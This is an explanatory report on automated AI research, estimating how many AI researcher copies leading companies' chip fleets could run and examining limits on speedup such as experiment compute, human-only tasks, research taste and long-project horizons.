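# Millions of automated AI researchers and the limits on progress after full automation

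## Automated AI research and the idea of a million digital researchers

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of the people who develop AI. By late 2026 it was routine at the leading companies. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, wrote most of these companies' code and ran many of their experiments, while people directed the work. If an AI system became as good as the human researchers, a company could run as many copies at once as its chips allowed, perhaps millions, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ. How much faster AI would then improve depends on what else research requires.

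### What AI researchers do

Most of the work follows a cycle. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way of filtering the text a model learns from. The researcher writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares the two. Often the change makes no difference, or a bug has spoiled the comparison, and the researcher tries again. Ideas that succeed go on to larger tests, because results from a small model can be misleading. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when training uses little. The changes that hold up then go into one large training run, which can take three months or more and produces the model the company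 releases.

Progress in AI comes from more computing power, better algorithms and better data. The data used to be mostly text from the internet and demonstrations by experts. In mathematics and coding, companies now rely more on tasks with checkable answers, where a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, use "software" to cover data, algorithms, code and the way a company organises its research. They separate software from hardware because the two improve at different speeds. New chips and data centres take years to build, whereas a company can use an improved model for the next round of research almost at once.

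### Computing power and algorithmic efficiency

A company uses its chips in three ways. Training compute produces the models the company releases. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers or for the company's own staff. Experiment compute (K) tests research ideas. A company with 100,000 chips might put 30,000 into training its next model, 50,000 into serving customers and 20,000 into experiments. Automated researchers are finished models, so they would run on inference compute. To run more of them, this company would have to take chips away from serving customers, training its next model, or running the automated researchers' experiments.

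Algorithmic efficiency (A) rises as the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls. If a company needed 10,000 chips for three months to train a model to a certain test score last year, and better methods let it do the same with 2,500 chips in the same time this year, then A has risen fourfold. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by A. If the company has also doubled its chips from 10,000 to 20,000, its effective compute has grown eightfold, and it can train a model that would have taken 80,000 chips under the old methods.

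Real gains have been about this large. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training about every four and a half months, or a little over sixfold a year. They also cite evidence that the price of running a model at a fixed level of capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task, partly because hardware became cheaper. The two measures need not move together, and only the cost of running a model directly affects how many copies fit on a set of chips. There is no agreed way to combine them into a single A, or to weigh cheaper models against models that can do new things, which adds uncertainty to most calculations of what automated researchers could achieve.

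### What full automation means

AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do every cognitive task of an AI company's research staff at least as well as people can. A company that uses agents to write all its code and run all its experiments has not reached this point if people are still better at judging which results deserve a large training run.

The definition concerns what the systems can do, so a company could meet it while keeping people in charge. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, says in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 that full automation with no need for human intervention is commonly called "recursive self-improvement". Some in the industry want to prevent or delay it. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal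 speed limit on recursive self-improvement to keep humans in the loop.

An automated researcher is one running copy of a system that does a human AI researcher's work. Copies may work faster than people and need no sleep, so a count of copies can understate the labour they supply. The usual correction is to count human-researcher equivalents, where one equivalent is the work of one person at normal speed and hours. A copy that works five times as fast as a person, for 24 hours a day instead of eight, counts as 15 equivalents on a working day. Research labour (L) is the sum of human and automated labour.

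After full automation, the effective number of researchers (L) depends on the efficiency of the AI software (A). Suppose a company's inference chips can run one million automated researchers. If those researchers halve the computing power that each copy needs, the same chips can run two million. Chan and colleagues express this relationship as L = kA, where k is a constant. Gains in training efficiency make the researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers also rises in proportion to training efficiency, but concede that this is questionable. They calculate that efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

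### From Good's argument to Aschenbrenner's forecast

The idea of such a loop is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

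Good's argument involves a single machine cleverer than any person and includes no estimate of speed. The idea of millions of automated researchers, with dates and growth rates, comes from "Situational Awareness", an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI. His argument requires only systems about as good as human AI researchers, in very large numbers.

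The essay measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) published the main figures in an abstract for Aschenbrenner's talk at Stanford that September. Computing power was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2, and algorithmic efficiency by about the same. Together they multiply effective compute by ten each year and by 10,000 in four years. Aschenbrenner added a third source of gains, "unhobbling", which covers changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent. He compared the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the difference between roughly a preschooler's abilities and those of a bright high-school student, and the trends pointed to another step of that size by 2027.

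That would bring AI to the level of an automated researcher. In the abstract, "hundreds of millions of AGIs" then automate AI research. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most mental work. According to unsigned notes on the essay, which are also titled *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected this to produce a decade of further progress in roughly one year.

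This is a strong claim. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of algorithmic progress multiply A by 100,000. On the 2024 trend, A doubled about every seven months. To fit that progress into one year, A would have to double about every three weeks, nearly 17 times in a row.

Aschenbrenner did not expect the earlier trends to last. According to the *summary of situational awareness the decade ahead*, he expected growth in spending to fall back towards the growth rate of the economy, about 2% a year. Chips had improved unusually fast because designers were adapting them to AI, for example by using less precise and therefore faster arithmetic, and those gains come only once. Algorithmic progress might slow as well, since by the end of the decade much of the world's best technical talent would already be working on AI and would have found many of the easier improvements. A million automated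 researchers would end the shortage of talent, but they would still face the harder problems that remained, so much of the later argument depends on how steeply the difficulty rises.

These forecasts date from 2024, and the record since then is mixed. The recent estimate has training efficiency doubling every four and a half months, faster than the rate Aschenbrenner extrapolated, although different measurement methods may explain part of the gap. The date of 2027 looks early by at least one company's plans. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, which would work under human supervision.

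### How much research companies had delegated by late 2026

At the end of November 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's primer, agents were writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also proposed and tested their own ideas. People set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI said in September that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

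The amount of work people hand to agents has risen just as steeply. In September, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents did three days of work for each day its researchers worked. By the end of November the figure was almost six days, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026), a German blog post about a letter from the AI Security Institute to the prime minister.

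Six days of agent work are worth less than six days of a researcher's work. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not increase as fast as its measures of agent activity. There is still some evidence of a faster pace. White told the committee that METR, an independent evaluator, had found Anthropic's models likely improving on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of an earlier period.

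### What might hold a million researchers back

Chan and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that the number of researchers matters. If there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, progress would probably slow dramatically. That is plausible, but it is weaker evidence that adding researchers would speed progress up as much. A laboratory that loses nine-tenths of its staff drops most of its projects, including good ones, while one that grows tenfold may spend much of the extra effort on ideas it had rightly passed over. Going from thousands of researchers to millions is also a far larger change than a factor of ten, and several things could limit how much it speeds up progress.

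The supply of chips determines how many copies can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming expert-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's.

Some work may stay with people, because AI systems are bad at it or because a company or government insists on human judgement. Even a small share of human work can greatly limit the overall speedup. If people keep a tenth of the work, nothing else changes, and the tasks must be done in sequence, then even infinitely fast machines would make the whole process only ten times faster.

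Adding more researchers also brings diminishing returns, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and some problems can't be solved until earlier ones are. For example, a thousand people cannot divide up a thousand-step proof and work on it at the same time if every step depends on the one before.

Computing power for experiments could also limit progress. If the number of researchers (L) grew a thousandfold while computing power (K) stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for testing ideas. How much this would slow progress depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones, and on whether choosing experiments more carefully can reduce the number needed.

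A training run takes months no matter how many researchers there are, unless they find ways to shorten it or to keep improving an existing model instead. Data may run short outside fields such as coding, where a computer can check answers quickly. In biology, new data may have to come from slow, costly work in the physical world. More chips, and the electricity to run them, would ease some of the other shortages, but they can be added only as fast as manufacturing and construction allow.

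The last limit is that ideas may get harder to find, as Aschenbrenner's mention of low-hanging fruit suggests. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it has taken more and more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. Fully automated AI research would differ from those fields because its results would enlarge its own workforce. If this workforce grew fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty, progress would accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. If the workforce grew too slowly, the initial burst of progress would fade.

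## How many automated researchers the available chips could run

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An automated researcher does all its reasoning and coding by producing tokens, so the number of researchers a company can run depends on how many tokens its chips produce each second and how many each researcher needs.

### From chips to researchers

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To produce a token, the model multiplies by each parameter it uses and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the cost depends on these active parameters. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that goes into useful operations. Together these give the output of a fleet:

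tokens per second = (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters)

A company with one million chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 10% utilisation, would perform 10²⁰ useful operations a second. A model with a trillion (10¹²) active parameters uses 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so the company could produce 50 million tokens a second. All four inputs are round assumptions, and the chip speed is a cautious one. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, gives nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip when it works with 8-bit numbers.

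The calculation also requires an estimate of how fast people think, measured in tokens. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from an estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute, which is around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or a little over eight a second. If we round this up to ten tokens a second for each researcher, the million chips could run five million researchers. If the company set aside a fifth of its chips for them, it could run one million.

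Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate the number of copies as A × I ÷ c, where I is the company's inference compute and c is the compute needed to run one researcher when A equals 1. The constant k in Chan and colleagues' L = kA is therefore I ÷ c. If research gets only a share of the inference compute, the number of copies shrinks in proportion.

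A company that can train such a model already has enough chips to run many copies of it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, three times as many as producing a token, because it also involves calculating how to adjust every parameter. Suppose the company trained its model on 5 × 10¹³ tokens over three months. If it used the same number of operations to run the model for the next three months, it would get 1.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or 19 million a second, enough for 1.9 million researchers at 10 tokens a second each. The model's size doesn't affect this count, since a model twice as large needs twice as many operations both to train and to run. Chips usually reach a lower utilisation when generating text than when training a model. If utilisation is 10% instead of 30%, the count falls to about 640,000.

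### Reasoning, memory and working hours

Ten tokens a second may be far too few, because current models reason at length before they answer, often in text that the user never sees. Epoch AI's alternative conversion relies on software tasks that METR uses to test models. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens, or 28 to 280 for each second of human work. At those rates, the fifth of the fleet that could run a million researchers at ten tokens a second would run only 36,000 to 360,000. The ratio varies with the task, and in translation GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

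Memory limits can further reduce the number of researchers the chips could run. For every token it writes, a model has to load its parameters and its KV cache, a stored record of the text it has already read and written. Longer text makes the cache larger, so the chips' arithmetic units sit idle for longer while it loads. Reading a long input also takes many operations, because the model compares each token with the earlier ones.

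Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how longer inputs would reduce the output of the world's stock of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, if they ran the open model Kimi K2.6. The chips could write 20 billion tokens a second when the model read 8,000 tokens for every thousand it wrote, six billion when it read 25,000, and only 500 million when it read 128,000. An agent working on a large codebase can easily need the longest of these inputs. If the 10% utilisation in the worked example holds for short inputs, a fortyfold fall would cut the million researchers to 25,000. The heavier reasoning would cut them further, to between 900 and 9,000, which may be no more than the number of human researchers they would replace.

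That is probably too pessimistic. In Epoch AI's calculation, the model reprocesses its whole input for every thousand tokens it writes. An agent that kept its cache between steps would avoid most of that work, though it would still have to load the cache for each new token. A trillion active parameters may also be too many. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has 50 billion to 300 billion, and a model of that size would multiply every count above by 3 to 20.

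Automated researchers can also work around the clock. A million copies that think at human speed would then be equivalent to three million human researchers working eight-hour days, or 4.2 million working 40-hour weeks.

### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

The same chips can run many copies slowly or fewer copies quickly. In Epoch AI's example, a rack of 72 GB200 chips needs about 0.9 milliseconds to load the trillion parameters of Kimi K2.6 from memory. The rack can then write one token for every copy it is serving, so several hundred copies can share a single load. With short inputs, total output keeps rising until the rack serves about 870 copies. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully busy and each additional copy slows the others. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches that point at only about 130 copies.

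The *Compute Forecast* is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which a company automates its research during 2027. It works through both extremes for a much larger model, with ten trillion parameters. It assumes 1,000 specialised chips, each as powerful as 100 H100s and with 17.8 terabytes of memory. The model takes up five terabytes on each chip and other uses take 1.8, which leaves 11 terabytes for caches. If each copy has about 20,000 tokens in view, each chip has room for 440 caches, so the 1,000 chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. The company could instead run fewer, faster copies by spreading the model over groups of ten chips and having each group serve only ten copies. That gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, more than a hundred times human thinking speed.

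Each fast copy works 30 times as quickly as a slow one, but the company can run only 1/440 as many, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, a loss of more than nine-tenths. The speed could still be worth the lost research labour on a problem whose steps must be done in order, because extra copies would mostly sit idle. AI 2027 forecasts that a company would choose something in between, averaging around 300,000 copies at about 20 times human speed.

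Commercial services already run models faster than the speed of human thought. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. If total output stayed at the worked example's 50 million tokens a second, that speed would support 1.4 million copies instead of five million. The smaller group would produce just as many tokens, so a count of copies means little without their speed.

### Published counts

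Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could run in the autumn of 2025. The estimate starts with the equivalent of 480,000 H100s running models, 44% of an estimated fleet of 1.1 million. At 5% to 30% utilisation, these chips would produce 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day from a model of GPT-5's estimated size. ChatGPT probably sent about four billion messages a day. If a message averaged 4,000 tokens and outside developers added a quarter to the total, GPT-5 produced around 20 trillion tokens a day, which is within that range.

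Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by the 240,000 tokens a person is assumed to think in a day gives about 80 million workers, while estimates based on METR's tasks range from 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate is seven million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, which reaches Aschenbrenner's "hundreds of millions". These figures are human-worker equivalents on tasks that models could already do, and they assume the use of all the inference chips, including those that served customers.

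An older method compares chips with the brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same 480,000 chips could run only about 100,000 workers, a seventieth of Epoch AI's central figure. The method's serious weakness is that nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, or whether a model needs as many to do the same work. A count based on tokens at least uses quantities that companies can measure.

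Epoch AI's figure of seven million scales down to 2.9 million for 200,000 chips, close to the three million equivalents that the worked example gives for a fifth of a million-chip fleet. The agreement is partly luck, because Epoch AI assumes a model several times smaller, which raises the count, but allows more tokens for each hour of human work, which lowers it.

AI 2027's numbers are much higher for the computing power involved. It forecasts that in early 2027, 300,000 copies of the ten-trillion-parameter model will each run at 230 tokens a second on the equivalent of 400,000 H100s. Their combined 69 million tokens a second would match the thinking of nearly seven million people, or about 21 million after accounting for the copies working around the clock. By the end of the year, it forecasts 600,000 copies of a smaller model, each running at 430 tokens a second, on more chips.

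The forecast derives these figures from memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can load data, but the chips seem unlikely to compute fast enough to reach them. By the formula above, generating 69 million tokens a second with a model this large would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. The 400,000 H100-equivalents can do only 8 × 10²⁰ with 8-bit numbers. Even if 4-bit arithmetic doubled that, the chips would have to run at almost 90% of their rated speed. At 10% of their rated 8-bit speed, they would produce about a seventeenth as many tokens, enough to match the thinking of 400,000 people.

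Even that is a large research staff compared with the frontier laboratories, which Epoch AI estimates employ around 10,000 people in total, many of them not researchers. The token method can also produce Chan and colleagues' estimate of at least millions of automated researchers for one leading developer, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's and reason briefly. If they reason heavily over long texts, the same chips might support only tens of thousands.

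### The laboratories' fleets

A fleet of a million chips is realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, whether owned or rented.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
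| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Under the worked example's assumptions, a company that uses a fifth of its chips for automated researchers can run as many researchers as it has chips in total. The middle column is therefore also a rough count of the researchers each company could run, from about 600,000 at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI.

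Developers rarely disclose which chips they use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the group often has to work backwards from electrical power or spending. It then converts each type of chip to H100 equivalents using its peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100s. This measures arithmetic speed, so it can mislead when memory limits the number of copies. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

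The estimates are also a year old, and the fleets have been growing quickly. OpenAI's use of electrical power tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, rising from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Because newer chips do more with each watt, its computing power grew about seventeenfold over the same two years. It has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If its fleet also tripled, it would end the year with about five million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's spending has grown faster, about fourfold a year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

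Google and Meta could also give their frontier laboratories more chips without waiting for new ones, by reassigning chips they already own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* notes that the two companies own about a third of the world's AI computing power, and that their frontier laboratories may use less than half of it. The rest goes to cloud customers and other parts of the business. If either company decided that automated research was worth more than these uses, it could move chips to its laboratory, although moving some of them would require breaking contracts or disrupting its own products.

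*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) likens running more copies of a model, as better software allows, to population growth. One of its estimates, based on a test of graduate-level science questions, implies that the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed score has been falling by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Pooling this with estimates of training efficiency gives a factor of 2.5. With a chip fleet that triples each year, either rate would multiply the possible number of researchers of fixed ability by roughly eight to ten annually. Companies may use part of that gain for larger models or longer reasoning, which would give them better researchers but fewer additional ones.

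The researchers' own work would take longer to enlarge the fleet. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that even a better chip design for existing factories would take many months to put into production. In the first few months after full automation, most new chips would therefore be ones the company had already ordered.

### Dividing the chips among their uses

Automated researchers would have to share chips with the work those chips already do. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D), including training. Anthropic now puts a larger share into R&D. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

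The chips that serve customers are the easiest to switch to running automated researchers, since they already run finished models. On the worked example's assumptions, a third of a fleet of one million chips could run about 1.7 million researchers. But customers' payments help fund the fleet, so a company that stopped serving them would find it harder to rent or buy the next one.

According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. A year of growth at that rate would multiply it about 4,000-fold, while the chip fleet would grow threefold. Unless the growth slows, the agents will soon compete with training runs and paying customers for chips.

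AI 2027 gives a best-guess forecast of how a leading company might divide its computing power. In 2026, 40% goes to training, 28% to customers, 20% to generating training data, 6% to experiments and 4% to running AI systems that help with research. By the end of 2027, the share for experiments has risen to 35%, while training has fallen to 20% and customers to 13%. Automated researchers get just 6%, even though by then they do almost all of the research. In the forecast, this share stays small because research labour is already abundant, and running more researchers would take computing power from experiments, which are scarce.

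A company that divides its chips in the best way between researchers and experiments may run far fewer researchers than it could. In the worked example, a researcher takes a fifth of a chip to run. Suppose each one also needs two chips for experiments to be useful, and the company has 500,000 chips left for research after setting aside enough for customers and training. Each researcher then takes 2.2 chips, so the company runs about 227,000 of them, with about 45,000 chips running the researchers and 455,000 running their experiments. The same chips could run 2.5 million researchers, but that would leave no chips for experiments.

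Under these conditions, more efficient software would do little to enlarge the workforce. If it halved the computing power needed to run each researcher, the total per researcher would fall from 2.2 chips to 2.1, and the company could run 238,000 researchers, an increase of 5%. Tadepalli's comparison with population growth leaves this out, because the model covers only the chips that run researchers. However, the fixed requirement of two chips per researcher for experiments is an assumption. If researchers could get by with a tenth as much computing power for experiments, the same 500,000 chips would support 1.25 million of them, and halving the computing power needed to run each one would increase their number by a third.

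## Research work that may stay with people

A company with enough chips to run a million automated researchers would still have to wait for people to do any work that AI could not do or that the company did not let it do.

### How leftover work limits the speedup

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and each step has to follow the one before. People keep five days of the work, and AI does the other 95 days' worth g times as fast. The project then takes 5 + 95/g days. If g is 10, that comes to 14.5 days, a speedup of 6.9. If g is 100, it comes to just under six days, a speedup of about 17. The project can never take less than five days, so the speedup can never pass 20. In general, if a share s of the work stays at human speed:

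speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ g)

As g grows, this approaches 1/s. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same argument about parallel processors in 1967, and programmers know it as Amdahl's law. Automating half of the work can at most double the speed, while increasing the automated share from 95% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 20 times to 100 times.

A laboratory runs many projects at once, and its staff can drop everything else to work on the steps that AI can't do. If 100 people used to spend 5% of their time choosing experiments and now spend all of it on that, they can choose 20 times as many. The limit is still 20-fold, and the laboratory can exceed it only by hiring more people who choose well or by spending less human time on each choice.

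The economist Charles Jones describes slow, essential tasks as "weak links". In this version of the argument, tasks are complements: doing more of one makes the others more valuable. As machines make some tasks cheap and plentiful, output depends more and more on the tasks that remain slow. How strict the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which here measures how easily one kind of research work can replace another. If people divide their time in the best way, the standard economic formula gives:

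speedup = [s + (1 − s) × g^(σ − 1)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

When σ = 0, every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and this is Amdahl's law. When σ is between 0 and 1, there is still a ceiling, but it can be far higher.

| Share of work left to people | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 25 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |

At σ = 1 or above, there is no ceiling on the speedup. For example, a team with too little time to pick the best of ten ideas can have machines try all ten, if it has the computing power. High ceilings are hard to reach, though. With 5% of the work left to people and σ at 0.5, machines 100 times as fast as people give a speedup of 48, well below the ceiling of 400.

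### What researchers expected in 2024

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers, on behalf of Epoch AI, which research tasks would be left to people. They thought AI would most easily take over writing prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs. Setting research directions and interpreting results seemed hardest to automate, because both require deep reasoning about new situations. They were unsure about planning experiments in detail, making code efficient, and organising training across many machines. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on putting ideas into practice.

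They disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected that within five years, agents could turn a plain-language description into working code and finished experiments, which might automate half or more of their work. One of the pessimists called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. Little more than two years later, the optimists look closer to the truth, at least at the leading companies.

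Owen's interviewees' ranking of the tasks has held up better than most of their dates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. Work on efficiency, which divided the interviewees, is now getting faster too. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task with a clear measure of success, but it shows why s is better thought of as shrinking than fixed.

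Owen's interviewees also thought high-level planning was crucial but spent relatively little time on it. If planning takes a twentieth of a researcher's week, research could still go up to 20 times faster with people doing all the planning.

### Research taste and results without a score

Research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, may be hard to automate because feedback on it is slow and incomplete. A researcher might wait months to learn whether a direction was good, and will probably never find out about the directions nobody tried. This makes it hard to teach research taste by training on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of task might not have sped up as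 much.

Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report still complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

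Interpreting results raises a similar difficulty. If a new training method improves a model's mathematics but makes its writing slightly worse, researchers have no formula for deciding whether to adopt it. METR tried to measure this kind of judgement in its report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models graded arguments worse than people did.

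According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" in designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but perhaps a design could meet METR's minimum standard without being worth running. Either way, the models improved a good deal in a year, though we can't tell from two verbal grades how soon they will match people.

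Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that many sceptics confuse AI being worse at some tasks with AI failing to improve at them. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks. The usual training methods still work on them but take longer, and some skill carries over from tasks with clear answers. Todd concedes that research taste may be improving more slowly than most abilities. If so, it could be one of the last parts of the job that people do better than AI, which would make s small but not yet zero.

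### Long projects and unwritten knowledge

Long projects are difficult partly because mistakes build up. An agent that misreads an early result can spend weeks building on the mistake. Training models for long projects is also harder, since a model can't make thousands of quick attempts at a project that takes a month.

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, they found that the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working month of about 170 hours in under ten months, and a working year of 2,000 hours in just under two years.

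Performance on companies' own work is much lower. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents completed 35% of delegated tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Part of that gain may come from staff delegating more suitable tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares this sort of company data with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's.

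A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant and METR's growth rate held, agents would reach any given horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on benchmarks. Naam finds that the gap has been widening, which would make the delay longer. These figures are a good reason to distrust forecasts that predict an automated laboratory directly from test scores. They are weaker evidence of a lasting limit, because success on the longer delegated tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

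Research teams know things that are not in any model's training data, such as which experiments failed last spring or which machines tend to break during a long run. Owen's interviewees raised this problem about organising large training runs, but were unsure how serious an obstacle it was. Work that depends on such knowledge is probably the weakest candidate for staying with people, because new employees also start without it and learn from colleagues, code and old records. Agents can read the code and records too, and their own logs will hold more of the history as they run more experiments. Anthropic has described Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken internal pipeline. The main difficulty may be the computing power needed to process all the code, records and logs.

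### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day into its shared codebase as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what this implied for labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the output of research staff. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI gave them no help with the other half. At σ = 1, eight times as much code then gives a labour uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Each addition of code is worth less than the last because the planning, thinking and discussion that go with it have not grown.

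Nobody knows the true σ, but the estimate barely depends on it, because researchers can move their time between tasks. If σ is 0.5, AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast to explain the eightfold rise, and researchers would spend only 17% of their time on it. They would put the time they saved into everything else, for an uplift of 2.75. If σ is 2, AI would have to make coding only 4.8 times as fast, but researchers would spend 83% of their time on it, and the uplift would be 2.91.

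The eightfold rise also counts against the strictest version of the ceiling. If coding and other work had to grow in fixed proportions, researchers who got their code instantly could at most double their other work, and would have no use for more than twice the code. Kwa thinks σ is probably at least 0.5, since a much lower value would mean Anthropic's staff spend hardly any time coding.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes do more harm. The estimate also depends on several other assumptions, which some of Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute. The most important is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote more code for a given task when they could use AI, about 1.83 times as much by a rough central estimate. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by the same factor,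 output has risen only 4.4-fold and the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also produce code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, or they may code more because they enjoy it.

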